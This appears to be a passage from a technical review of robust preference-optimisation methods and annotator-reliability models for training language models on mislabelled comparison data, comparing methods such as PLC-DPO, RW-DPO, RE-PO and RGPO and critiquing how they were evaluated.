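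The main experiments trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on data with up to 40% of the labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, a large dataset in which a language model rated the responses, flipping 40% of the labels left DPO with 51.9% accuracy on unflipped test pairs, barely above chance. cDPO reached 53.9%, rDPO 47.7% and FA-DPO 70.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, DPO reached 65.0% and FA-DPO 78.9%.

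These large gains are partly due to how the researchers created the errors. They drew a random logistic model over the same kinds of feature and reversed every label whose predicted flip rate exceeded 0.8. This made every label in one region of the feature space wrong and left the rest unchanged. FA-DPO used only the length features in these runs, so its flip model did not exactly match the one that produced the errors, but it had the right form and the errors followed a very regular pattern. Human errors are unlikely to have such a sharp boundary.

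### Letting the model overrule the label

A simpler approach skips the features and treats the model's disagreement with a label as evidence against it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their confidence loss mixes the label with the student's own answer:

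(1 − α) · (loss against the label) + α · (loss against the model's own answer).

The model's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The target for the labelled response stays at 1 if that answer agrees with the label and falls to 1 − α if it doesn't. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually to 0.75 for their largest student models. At that value, a student that gives a label a probability of 0.1 moves up to 0.25 and stops, so the label softens the prediction but cannot reverse it. If α is below one half, the target stays above one half and the label can still reverse the prediction.

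With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this let the student recover a median of nearly 80% of the performance gap on language classification tasks, up from about 25%. Students recovered far less of the gap on ChatGPT's preference data, the setting closest to this one. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tried a version of the loss and several other changes with open models, and found no large and consistent improvement over ordinary training on the weak labels. Charikar and colleagues proved in the same year, for a regression problem, that a student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The proof assumes that the truth is something the student can learn, so a student's disagreement with its supervisor is not by itself evidence that the student is right.

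R3M, a 2024 method for preference data, adds a separate correction δ to each comparison's margin and charges for it in proportion to its size. For a charge of λ per unit, the loss is

−log σ(d + δ) + λ|δ|.

If the model strongly contradicts a label, raising δ until σ(d + δ) = 1 − λ minimizes the loss. The label's gradient on the margin then has size λ, however extreme the contradiction. At λ = 0.3, a mistaken label whose gradient would be 0.9 under DPO has a gradient of 0.3. R3M therefore limits a suspicious label's influence but never reverses its direction.

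#### Clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the option of a tie. Their method, posterior label correction, starts by standardising each pair's margin:

z = (d − average margin) / (standard deviation of the margins),

using running values from recent training. It then computes three scores, one for each state the label might be in:

- clean: starting weight + z/τ₁
- flipped: starting weight − z/τ₁
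- tied: starting weight − |z|/τ₂

A softmax converts the scores into three weights that add up to 1. The method multiplies the ordinary loss by the clean weight, the reversed loss by the flipped weight, and a loss that shrinks the margin by the tied weight. It then blends the result with plain DPO. If the three weights are equal, the pair trains exactly as under DPO, and the correction has more influence as one weight becomes dominant.

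Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it can treat a label as probably flipped even when the model favours the chosen response. Suppose the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a pair has a margin of 0.5. The model gives the chosen response a 62% probability of being preferred. But the margin is one standard deviation below average (z = −1), so with equal starting weights and the default settings, the method gives 91% of the weight to the flipped state and pushes the margin down. In one test, "flipped" had the largest weight for 26% of pairs, although the researchers had reversed only 5% of the labels. Part of PLC-DPO's effect may therefore come from lowering the margins of pairs on which the model is merely less sure than usual.

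#### A weight for every label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and models the probability of its label as

wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d).

This is the forward correction with ε = 1 − w. Training uses the label as given when w = 1, ignores it when w = ½ and reverses it when w = 0, as in the table of pushes above.

Without a restriction the method could explain away any label by lowering its weight, so it charges for doing so. The charge starts at zero for w = 1, rises as w falls, and levels off below a chosen point. A full reversal therefore has a finite cost, which a strong enough contradiction can justify. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the language model:

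1. Train briefly with plain DPO.
2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of the spread of recent margins, without subtracting the average, so that a negative value still means disagreement.
3. Keep w = 1 for every label that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly.
4. Lower w for the other labels, by more where the contradiction is stronger.
5. Train the language model with the new weights, and repeat.

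Whether a label can be reversed depends on the settings. The language-model experiments used a cut of 0.85, so a label lost weight only if its margin was more than 0.85 units of spread below zero. With those settings, no weight could fall below 0.54, so training nearly ignored the most suspicious labels but reversed none. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.1, the label pushes with a force of about 0.015 at a weight of 0.54, compared with 0.9 under DPO.

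### What one label can reveal

All these methods face the limit that *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves for a single label. If flipped and intact labels are equally likely, even a developer who knows the true margin d will misjudge a label with a probability of at least

1/(1 + e^|d|),

which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. The best rule calls a label flipped when it contradicts the margin, and it goes wrong whenever the annotator's original choice, before any flip, was the less popular response.

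Flips are normally rarer than intact labels, which makes a contradiction weaker evidence of a flip. With a flip rate of 0.2, Bayes' rule gives a contradicting label a 40% chance of being flipped at a margin of 1 and an 83% chance at a margin of 3. A flip is the more likely explanation only above a margin of log 4, or 1.39. Below that, a method that reverses every contradicted label wrongly reverses more labels than it corrects, even with perfect knowledge of the true preferences. Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires margins on the order of log n. For 20,000 comparisons, log n is about 9.9, which means odds of 20,000 to one on every pair.

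Simulations in the same paper test this with true preferences that are known exactly. Each comparison is a list of features, and the true margin is a weighted sum of them. The *angle error* is the angle, in radians, between the learned weights and the true ones. The direction of the weights determines how the model ranks responses, while the *relative error* also counts errors in their scale. Each method's settings were chosen using clean validation labels.

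| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle error, flips tied to a feature | Angle error, flips only on obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| Forward correction, one rate | 0.385 | 0.571 | 0.093 |
| Discarding suspicious labels | 0.410 | 0.576 | 0.095 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.577 | 0.111 |
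| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.566 | 0.092 |

The middle column is closest to the problem these methods are meant to solve. The flips there depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as when annotators make more mistakes on long answers. Because the features were also skewed, the errors pulled DPO in the wrong direction. RW-DPO reduced the angle error from 0.591 to 0.566 radians (about 34 to 32 degrees). With correct labels, it would have been 9 degrees. With 40% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO did slightly worse than DPO (1.022 against 1.016).

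RW-DPO, which uses thousands of separate weights, had the lowest error of the practical methods in every column. Forward correction with a single well-chosen rate came within 0.005 each time, so the separate weights added very little.

The last column covers mistakes, such as a slip of the mouse, on obvious pairs with true margins of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels, and an R3M-style correction flagged 35% of the correct labels. A more aggressive setting of RW-DPO, designed to reverse labels, reversed 27% of the flips when they could occur at margins as low as 1.5, and 85% when they were restricted to margins above 4.5. These methods detect slips better than other errors. Discarding suspicious labels also worked well, so most of the benefit came from removing false information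 rather than recovering the true label.

### Tests on language models

The main language-model test of RW-DPO, published in October 2026, used 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and trained for two passes, with three random seeds for each setting. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared each trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A score of 50 means the two were equally good.

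| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

The two per-comparison methods clearly beat the constant corrections, and their scores did not fall as the researchers flipped more labels. Models trained on data with 30% false labels even beat the DPO model trained on the original data.

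Finding the false labels can explain only part of RW-DPO's gain. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. Of the labels it flagged, 24% were flipped when the flip rate was 10%, and 50% were when it was 30%. At a flip rate of 20%, about 16% of the labels that kept their full weight were false. DPO lost about four points between 10% and 20% flips, so reducing the rate from 20% to 16% should gain a point or two, whereas RW-DPO gained 12. This comparison understates the value of the flags, because DPO's updates are largest where the model's ranking contradicts the label, which gives the flagged labels outsized influence. Even so, it is hard to see how flags of this quality could account for the whole gain.

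PLC-DPO got the same scores but was even worse at finding the flipped labels. It put about 11% of its weight on the reversed label, whether or not the pair had been flipped. But the researchers calculated this from the finished model, which had already trained on every label twice. The method may have separated the pairs better earlier in training.

The methods whose responses the judge rated best were the worst at predicting the dataset's preferences. On held-out pairs without added flips, cDPO matched the dataset's label 66.2% of the time on average, DPO 65.2%, RW-DPO 63.0% and PLC-DPO 62.4%.

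#### The 57-cell comparison

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO more widely, on 57 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark. They measured win rates against DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO's mean win rate was 60.5%, and its lowest in any combination was 41.2%. The runner-up, listed as rDPO, averaged 55.5%, and ROPO averaged 46.7%.

The paper's description of its baseline settings doesn't show which loss the researchers ran as "rDPO". For this baseline, the paper cites Park and colleagues' *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, which is about stopping DPO from favouring long answers. It cites Ray Chowdhury and colleagues elsewhere, when it discusses losses for random flips. The 55.5% is therefore poor evidence for or against robust DPO.

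| Training data | PLC-DPO | "rDPO" | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (21 cells) | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden (15 cells) | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar-60k (14 cells) | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k (7 cells) | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |

HH-Golden contributes much of the average. Without it, PLC-DPO's mean is 55.6% and the "rDPO" mean is 47.1%. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean, PLC-DPO did no better than DPO.

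After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in those two datasets, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose to 72.3% and 69.5%. This is the expected pattern for a method that repairs labels, which should change little on good data and help more as errors accumulate. ROPO, which discards suspicious pairs, reached 69.3% and 68.7%, so reversing labels gained at most three points over filtering.

Only the tie state was checked against disagreement between human annotators. On MultiPref, its average weight was 0.081 where annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most called a tie. The averages rise in the expected order, but the differences are small. In one set of tests, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

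### Gains without added errors

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO on UltraFeedback even without deliberately flipped labels. After one pass through the data, they scored 48.5 and 48.8 against the two-pass DPO model, while one-pass DPO scored 37.8. Three explanations are plausible, with different implications for how far developers should trust the corrections.

UltraFeedback may contain real errors that the methods repair, though estimates of how many vary widely. The automated tool that Pan and colleagues used flagged 6% of UltraFeedback's responses, while the Skywork reward model's rankings differed from the labels on 22.9% of the pairs that Cho and colleagues checked. But PLC-DPO had its largest advantage on HH-Golden, which is hard to explain as error repair. HH-Golden's preferred responses are deliberate improvements, so few of its labels should be wrong, and plain DPO can learn to predict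 98.9% of them.

The methods may also make the model move further for the same amount of training. Labels that contradict the model normally limit its margins. In the running example, where 74% of the labels favour A, ignoring the other 26% pushes the predicted preference from 0.74 toward 1. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that down-weighting makes the margins grow with each round. The one-pass results are consistent with this explanation, since a second pass of plain DPO closed most of the gap. But when Cho and colleagues rescaled the margins without any correction, the model won only 51.2% of comparisons with DPO, against 59.0% for the full method. Comparing models that have drifted equally far from the reference model would better test this explanation.

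The third possibility is that the corrections shift the model toward the judge's preferences. The judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, was itself trained on preference data, and it may share some preferences with the language model, such as one for thorough answers. PLC-DPO would then reverse labels that also conflict with the judge's preferences, and the judge would score the resulting model higher.

One of the paper's diagnostics has this problem. Cho and colleagues report that the weight on the flipped state predicts disagreement between the dataset and an "independent" reward model, with an AUROC of 0.779. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair on which the two disagree gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen pair on which they agree, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But the paper cites the same source for the independent model as for the judge. The result therefore shows that the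 method and its judge conflict with many of the same labels, but not whether those labels are wrong.

A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, also preferred PLC-DPO's responses to DPO's, but by roughly half the margin the reward model had given. Claude compared the 7-billion-parameter models on 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and 80 from Vicuna, two sets of general requests, and preferred PLC-DPO's responses 56.8% and 61.3% of the time. The reward model's figures were 61.4% and 76.9%, using all 805 prompts for AlpacaEval 2. Under Claude, ROPO was half a win behind PLC-DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

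FA-DPO shows the opposite pattern on UltraFeedback without added flips. Its accuracy on test labels was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but their win rates were nearly identical, at 66.9% and 67.0%, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Accuracy and win rate evidently measure different things, and neither shows whether a particular correction was right. A more direct test would be to show people the flagged comparisons and ask for reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, or to use questions with checkable answers.

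### When the model starts out wrong

A method that uses the model's predictions to judge the labels can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model has learned something false, the labels that contradict it look flipped. The method lowers or reverses their weight, which makes the model more confident, and on the next pass the same labels look even more likely to be flipped.

In RW-DPO's equation, reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A model that treats every label as correct therefore fits the data exactly as well as a model with the opposite preferences that treats every label as reversed. The penalty for lowering weights favours the first solution when most labels are right, and starting from a DPO fit steers training toward it. Neither helps if the DPO fit is wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes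 a case where a minority of flipped labels, all in one region of the feature space, leads DPO to learn the wrong standard. RW-DPO then starts from that standard and stays near it.

The popular misconception from earlier shows the same effect. With 34% of labels favouring the true answer, plain DPO gives the false answer a probability of 0.66, which preserves some trace of the disagreement. If the true labels fall below RW-DPO's cut and their weight drops to 0.54, they have too little influence for any finite margin to balance the two groups, and the false answer's predicted probability moves toward 1.

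#### Safeguards

The methods all delay their corrections. RW-DPO used plain DPO for the first 43 of 621 updates, and PLC-DPO did so for the first 7% of training. PLC-DPO also strengthens its corrections gradually and uses a confidence gate to limit them where no state dominates. It holds the state weights fixed during each update so that the model cannot lower its loss by reclassifying a label. Only 1.9% of its total correction came in the first fifth of training. Without the warm-up and the confidence gate, its average win rate fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO.

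With 20% of labels flipped at random, the flipped state's weight averaged 0.47 on the false labels and 0.20 on the others, with an AUROC of 0.731. Cho and colleagues then extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.734, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. If early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves, the longer warm-up should have improved detection noticeably.

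That is decent evidence against self-confirmation under random flips, where plain DPO already learns the right ordering and a longer warm-up only strengthens it. But if most labels of some kind are wrong, the model learns the error during warm-up. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the language model and its reference share systematic errors.

Their test with flips concentrated on hard pairs is less reassuring. The average weight on the flipped state rose with the number of flips, as they had hoped. But with 5% of labels flipped, that weight averaged 0.07 for false labels and 0.28 for untouched ones, so the method rated the untouched labels as more likely to be wrong. The AUROC was 0.293, well below chance, and rose to 0.493 with 20% flips and 0.592 with 30%. One explanation is that the model already favors the worse response on hard pairs, so false labels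 match its preferences better than correct ones do.

#### Looking for other evidence

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, look for a signal that doesn't depend on the labels. They first work out what the weights should be. If a share q of labels favours A and the clean share is p, weighted training recovers p when

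(weight of labels for A) / (weight of labels for B) = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

In the running example, p is 0.9 and q is 0.74, so labels for A should count 3.2 times as much as labels for B. Since nobody knows p, the method trains a small network to choose the weights, using consistency as a substitute for clean labels:

1. Take a trial training step with the current weights.
2. Translate some training prompts into Chinese and back, which rewords them.
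3. Record which response the updated model favours for the original prompt, if it is at least 60% confident.
4. Adjust the weight network so that the model favours the same response for the reworded prompt.

The weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can reduce a label's influence but not reverse it. On Reddit summaries with 20% random flips, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. The gap narrowed as the flip rate rose, and on HH-RLHF with 40% flips it almost disappeared (0.519 against 0.498). With GPT-5.1 as judge, the method beat DPO on 61–62% of the summaries at every flip rate, with ties counted separately.

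Much simpler weights did about as well in some settings. Using σ(d) itself as the weight gave 61.5% on summaries with 30% of labels flipped, against 61.1% for the trained network. With 20% flipped, it gave only 55.0%, against 61.6%. Qu and colleagues also trained the weight network on a small set of clean labels. This did worse than training it for consistency in four of the six settings, perhaps because a small clean set doesn't cover every kind of prompt, and slightly better in the other two.

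Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, uses similar examples as evidence of which ratings are wrong. It is designed for reward models that score one response at a time. It matches ratings to the model's scores for responses with a similar meaning, using a fixed measure of similarity, but leaves a chosen share of the ratings unmatched. These ratings, which fit badly with the scores for similar responses, are dropped from training.

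Both approaches can expose an isolated labelling error, since the rest of the data contradicts it. An error that the model makes consistently is much harder to expose. A model that has learned that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will choose that answer however someone words the question, and if most annotators believe it too, the labels on similar questions will contain the same error.

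## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

None of the methods so far considers who gave each label. If several people label the same items and the developer knows who chose what, the pattern of agreement gives some idea of who makes mistakes. Training can then rely more on the accurate annotators.

### Error tables and weighted votes

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for estimating annotator reliability, originally for use with patient records. Doctors who question the same patient can record different answers, and often nobody knows which is right. In the Dawid–Skene model, every item has a hidden true category and every annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of each label for each true category. The table could show, for example, that one doctor records mild cases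 as severe more often than severe cases as mild.

The tables would be easy to fill in if someone knew the true categories, and the categories would be easy to estimate from the tables. The method alternates between the two:

1. Guess each item's category, for instance by majority vote.
2. Fill in each annotator's table by counting how often each label goes with each estimated category.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each category for every item.
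4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This procedure is an example of expectation–maximisation, or EM.

In the simplest case, there are two equally likely answers, and an annotator has the same accuracy, a, whichever answer is correct. Their vote then adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds of the answer they chose. Suppose one annotator with 90% accuracy picks A and five with 60% accuracy pick B. The vote for A has a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the five votes for B have a combined weight of 5 × log(0.6/0.4) = 2.03. The difference of 0.17 gives A a probability of 54%, even though five of the six annotators chose B.

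*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) writes the full model as the same kind of vote, in which each label adds the logarithm of its probability under each possible answer. This lets the model use annotators who lean toward one category. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, while the third misses only 10% of category 1 items. Only 20% of all items belong to category 1. The model gives category 1 a probability of 0.11, and would give it only 0.34 if both categories were equally common.

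Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that EM often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1 when samples are small. An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 100% gets an infinite weight, even if the estimate comes from only five labels. Their software adds a prior equivalent to about eight imaginary labels, 60% of them correct. An annotator who gets five out of five labels right then has an estimated accuracy of about 75% and a weight of 1.1.

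### Careless annotators and imprecise ones

For preferences, it is usually arbitrary which response gets the name A, so one number per annotator can replace the table. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, assumes that annotator k reports the true preference with probability η_k and the opposite one otherwise:

P(annotator k chooses A) = η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k) σ(−d).

This is forward correction with a separate flip rate, 1 − η_k, for each person.

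*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) points out that an annotator who tends to pick whatever is on the left gets an η near 0.5, so Crowd-BT gives their answers almost no weight. The paper proposes a model that tries to recover the useful answers. It assumes that each annotator sometimes judges the items and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features such as position, and it estimates how strongly each person reacts to each feature. The developer has to list the irrelevant features in advance, which is easy for position but harder for length, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

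Other models give each annotator a *rationality parameter* γ_k, which multiplies the margin:

P(annotator k chooses A) = σ(γ_k d).

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares ranking methods of both kinds and calls this parameter the annotator's precision. An annotator with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, while others make more mistakes as the responses get closer in quality.

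The table shows how often an annotator of each kind would choose the better response.

| Margin for the better response (d) | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Rationality, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.80 | 0.993 |

Up to a margin of about 2, it would take a great many labels to tell these two annotators apart. On easy pairs, though, the Crowd-BT annotator still picks the worse response one time in five, as an inattentive person might. The other annotator has trouble with fine distinctions but rarely misses an obvious one.

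If someone picks the worse response in a pair with a margin of 10, their label pushes the margin down with a force of 0.50 under the rationality model. Under Crowd-BT the force is about 0.0001, because the model includes a chance of careless errors. Fitting the rationality model to a careless annotator also undervalues their other labels. To fit a 20% error rate at a margin of 10, γ has to fall to 0.14. The model then predicts that the same person will be right only 58% of the time at a margin of 2.2, when the true figure is 74%.

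The annotators' rationality parameters, γ, have no natural scale. Doubling every γ and halving every margin leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, perhaps by setting the average γ to 1. Under DPO, that choice affects how far training moves the language model from the reference model.

### RE-PO

*RE-PO* puts Crowd-BT's equation inside language-model training. For each label it calculates w, the probability that the label is correct, given the annotator's reliability η and the model's current margin d for the chosen response. By Bayes' rule,

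log(w/(1 − w)) = d + log(η/(1 − η)).

The model's margin therefore works like the vote of one more annotator. If η is 0.9 and the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1, the two terms cancel and w is 0.5. Training then uses w as the target for the chosen response and 1 − w as the target for the other. It also moves the annotator's η toward the average w of their labels.

In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for the topic of a text as a single number from 1 to 14. Both responses start with the right number, but the response marked as preferred then invents and answers a string of unrelated questions. The method gives that preference label a 3.7% chance of being correct, which seems about right.

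The paper proves that repeated updates recover an annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the language model already predicts the true preference probabilities, which is what training is meant to achieve. The paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

RE-PO's main experiments used data with no annotator identities, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one "virtual annotator". With only one reliability η to estimate, RE-PO is forward correction with a flip rate learned during training. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% under DPO to 35.5%, and Llama-3-8B's from 40.8% to 44.1%. Robust DPO scored 28.1% and 37.3%. Mistral's seven-point gain depended on starting η at 0.9. Starting it at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99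 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%.

MultiPref is a better test because it identifies its 227 annotators. RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate there from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. But these results compare RE-PO only with plain DPO. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one η shared by all annotators would show how much of the gain came from knowing which annotator gave each label.

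### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Dawid and Skene's method. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), finishes estimating reliability before it trains the language model, so the model doesn't affect the scores. RGPO builds a table for each annotator with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It then drops every comparison whose most likely true answer is a tie, and gives more weight to the remaining comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

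The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.6 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| DPO on MultiPref | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO with RGPO on MultiPref | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| DPO with RGPO on HelpSteer2 | 29.4 | 31.8 | 36.7 |

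RGPO's gains over DPO are modest, and on HelpSteer2 two of its three scores stay below the starting model's. With Qwen2.5-7B, two of its six scores are slightly lower than DPO's. RGPO improved SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, much more, raising one of Qwen's win rates from 69.1% to 85.4%.

Much of RGPO's benefit may come from discarding contested comparisons. It classed 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2 as ties, while a plain vote classed 12% of each as ties. Huang and colleagues tried removing the MultiPref comparisons that annotators had felt least sure about, which gave an adjusted win rate of 36.1%, compared with 38.3% for RGPO. A more direct test would remove the most evenly split comparisons without considering annotator reliability.

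HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so RGPO treats everyone listed first for a comparison as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on up to six. The reliability scores for these six positions range from 0.48 to 0.70. If the order were random, each position would mix the same people and all six would look equally reliable, so Huang and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But the first three positions resemble one another and differ from the rest. This could happen if the later annotators mostly saw contested items, and low reliability at those positions would then reflect harder questions.

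The two methods score the same 227 MultiPref annotators differently. RE-PO puts most of them near 1, while RGPO's scores average 0.646. RGPO averages accuracy over three possible answers, so guessing would score only a third. RE-PO uses two answers, and its preference model already accounts for people splitting on close calls, so less of the disagreement is attributed to unreliable annotators. A reliability score therefore means little outside the model that produced it. RGPO's lowest scores, below 0.4, mostly belong to people who labelled very few items.

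### What agreement can reveal

It may seem odd that agreement can measure accuracy when nobody has the answers. Three annotators are enough to see how it works. Suppose they err independently, and equally often in both directions. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a₁₂ = η₁η₂ + (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂), which means 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1).

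The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining the three leaves only one unknown:

(2η₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.64, so annotator 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

The calculation needs people to label the same items. RE-PO avoids this requirement because the language model connects similar comparisons, but it then scores people by their agreement with the model. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) study chatbot users, who share no items because each judges answers to their own questions. They propose drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model, since attentive users should favour the stronger one more often. But a user who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time could be attentive and find it better 60% of the time,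 or could pay attention to only a fifth of the comparisons and guess on the rest, when the stronger model's answer is always better. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li have experts label a few dozen comparisons to find out how often the stronger model wins. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would still look inattentive.

Deciding whether an annotator is right 90% or 10% of the time requires a further assumption, because reversing all the estimated answers and accuracies fits the labels equally well, as it did with RW-DPO's weights. Developers therefore assume that most annotators do better than chance, either by starting from a majority vote or by using a prior like the one in Pullin and colleagues' software. This is reasonable for a dataset as a whole, but it can fail on questions where most annotators share a misconception, and the annotators who know better then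 get low scores.

#### Annotators who copy the same source

The formula also assumes that annotators make errors independently. Suppose annotator 1 is right 90% of the time, while annotators 2 and 3 paste every comparison into the same AI assistant, which is right 70% of the time. Annotator 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of items, and annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other on every item. The formula estimates that annotators 2 and 3 are 100% accurate and annotator 1 is 66% accurate. The final labels therefore follow the assistant and are 70% accurate, whereas annotator 1's labels alone would have been 90% accurate.

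Knowing everyone's true accuracy would not fully solve this. In the earlier example, five annotators with 60% accuracy nearly outweighed one with 90%. If all five got their answer from the same source, they should count as a single vote with a weight of 0.41, and the probability of A should be 86% instead of 54%.

Milder versions of the problem are common, because people find the same items difficult or share habits such as preferring longer answers. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names and so agreed more than their accuracy justified. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (Liao, Kar and Fidler, 2021) found that annotation looked much cheaper when simulated workers made uniformly random errors than when their mistakes followed human patterns. RE-PO's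 reliability estimates tracked the true values closely, but that test also used artificial noise. Some extensions of Dawid–Skene estimate correlations between workers, but they can detect these only if the workers have labeled enough of the same items.

#### Annotators with different values

Reliability models treat a lasting difference in values as error. Suppose 80% of annotators judge responses by usefulness and 20% by caution. Everyone applies their own standard perfectly, and the standards conflict on half the comparisons. The cautious annotators then match the consensus only half the time, which is no better than chance, so the model gives them an accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero. On the disputed comparisons, plain training would give the more useful response a probability of 0.8, which at least reflects the disagreement of a fifth of annotators, while Crowd-BT would move that probability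 toward 1.

If the standards conflicted on 70% of comparisons, the cautious annotators would have an accuracy of 0.3 and a weight of −0.85. Their choice of A would then count as evidence for B, even when both groups prefer A.

Bugakova and colleagues recognise that people with minority preferences are neither spammers nor malicious, and they allow for chance variation in preferences. But Bradley–Terry treats each label as a separate draw from the same probability. If someone repeatedly departs from the consensus in the same direction, a model with a single quality score per annotator can only lower that person's score. Huang and colleagues say that RGPO's hidden "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer. The language model still trains on that summary, so the minority loses influence anyway.

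#### Skill that depends on the topic

A single score also hides differences in expertise. Suppose a programmer is right on 95% of coding questions and 55% of medical ones, and a nurse is right on 60% of coding questions and 80% of medical ones. If each labels both kinds equally often, their average accuracies are 75% and 70%. When they disagree on a medical question, a model using these averages gives the programmer's answer a 56% chance of being correct. If it used their accuracies on medical questions instead, it would give the nurse's answer a 77% chance.

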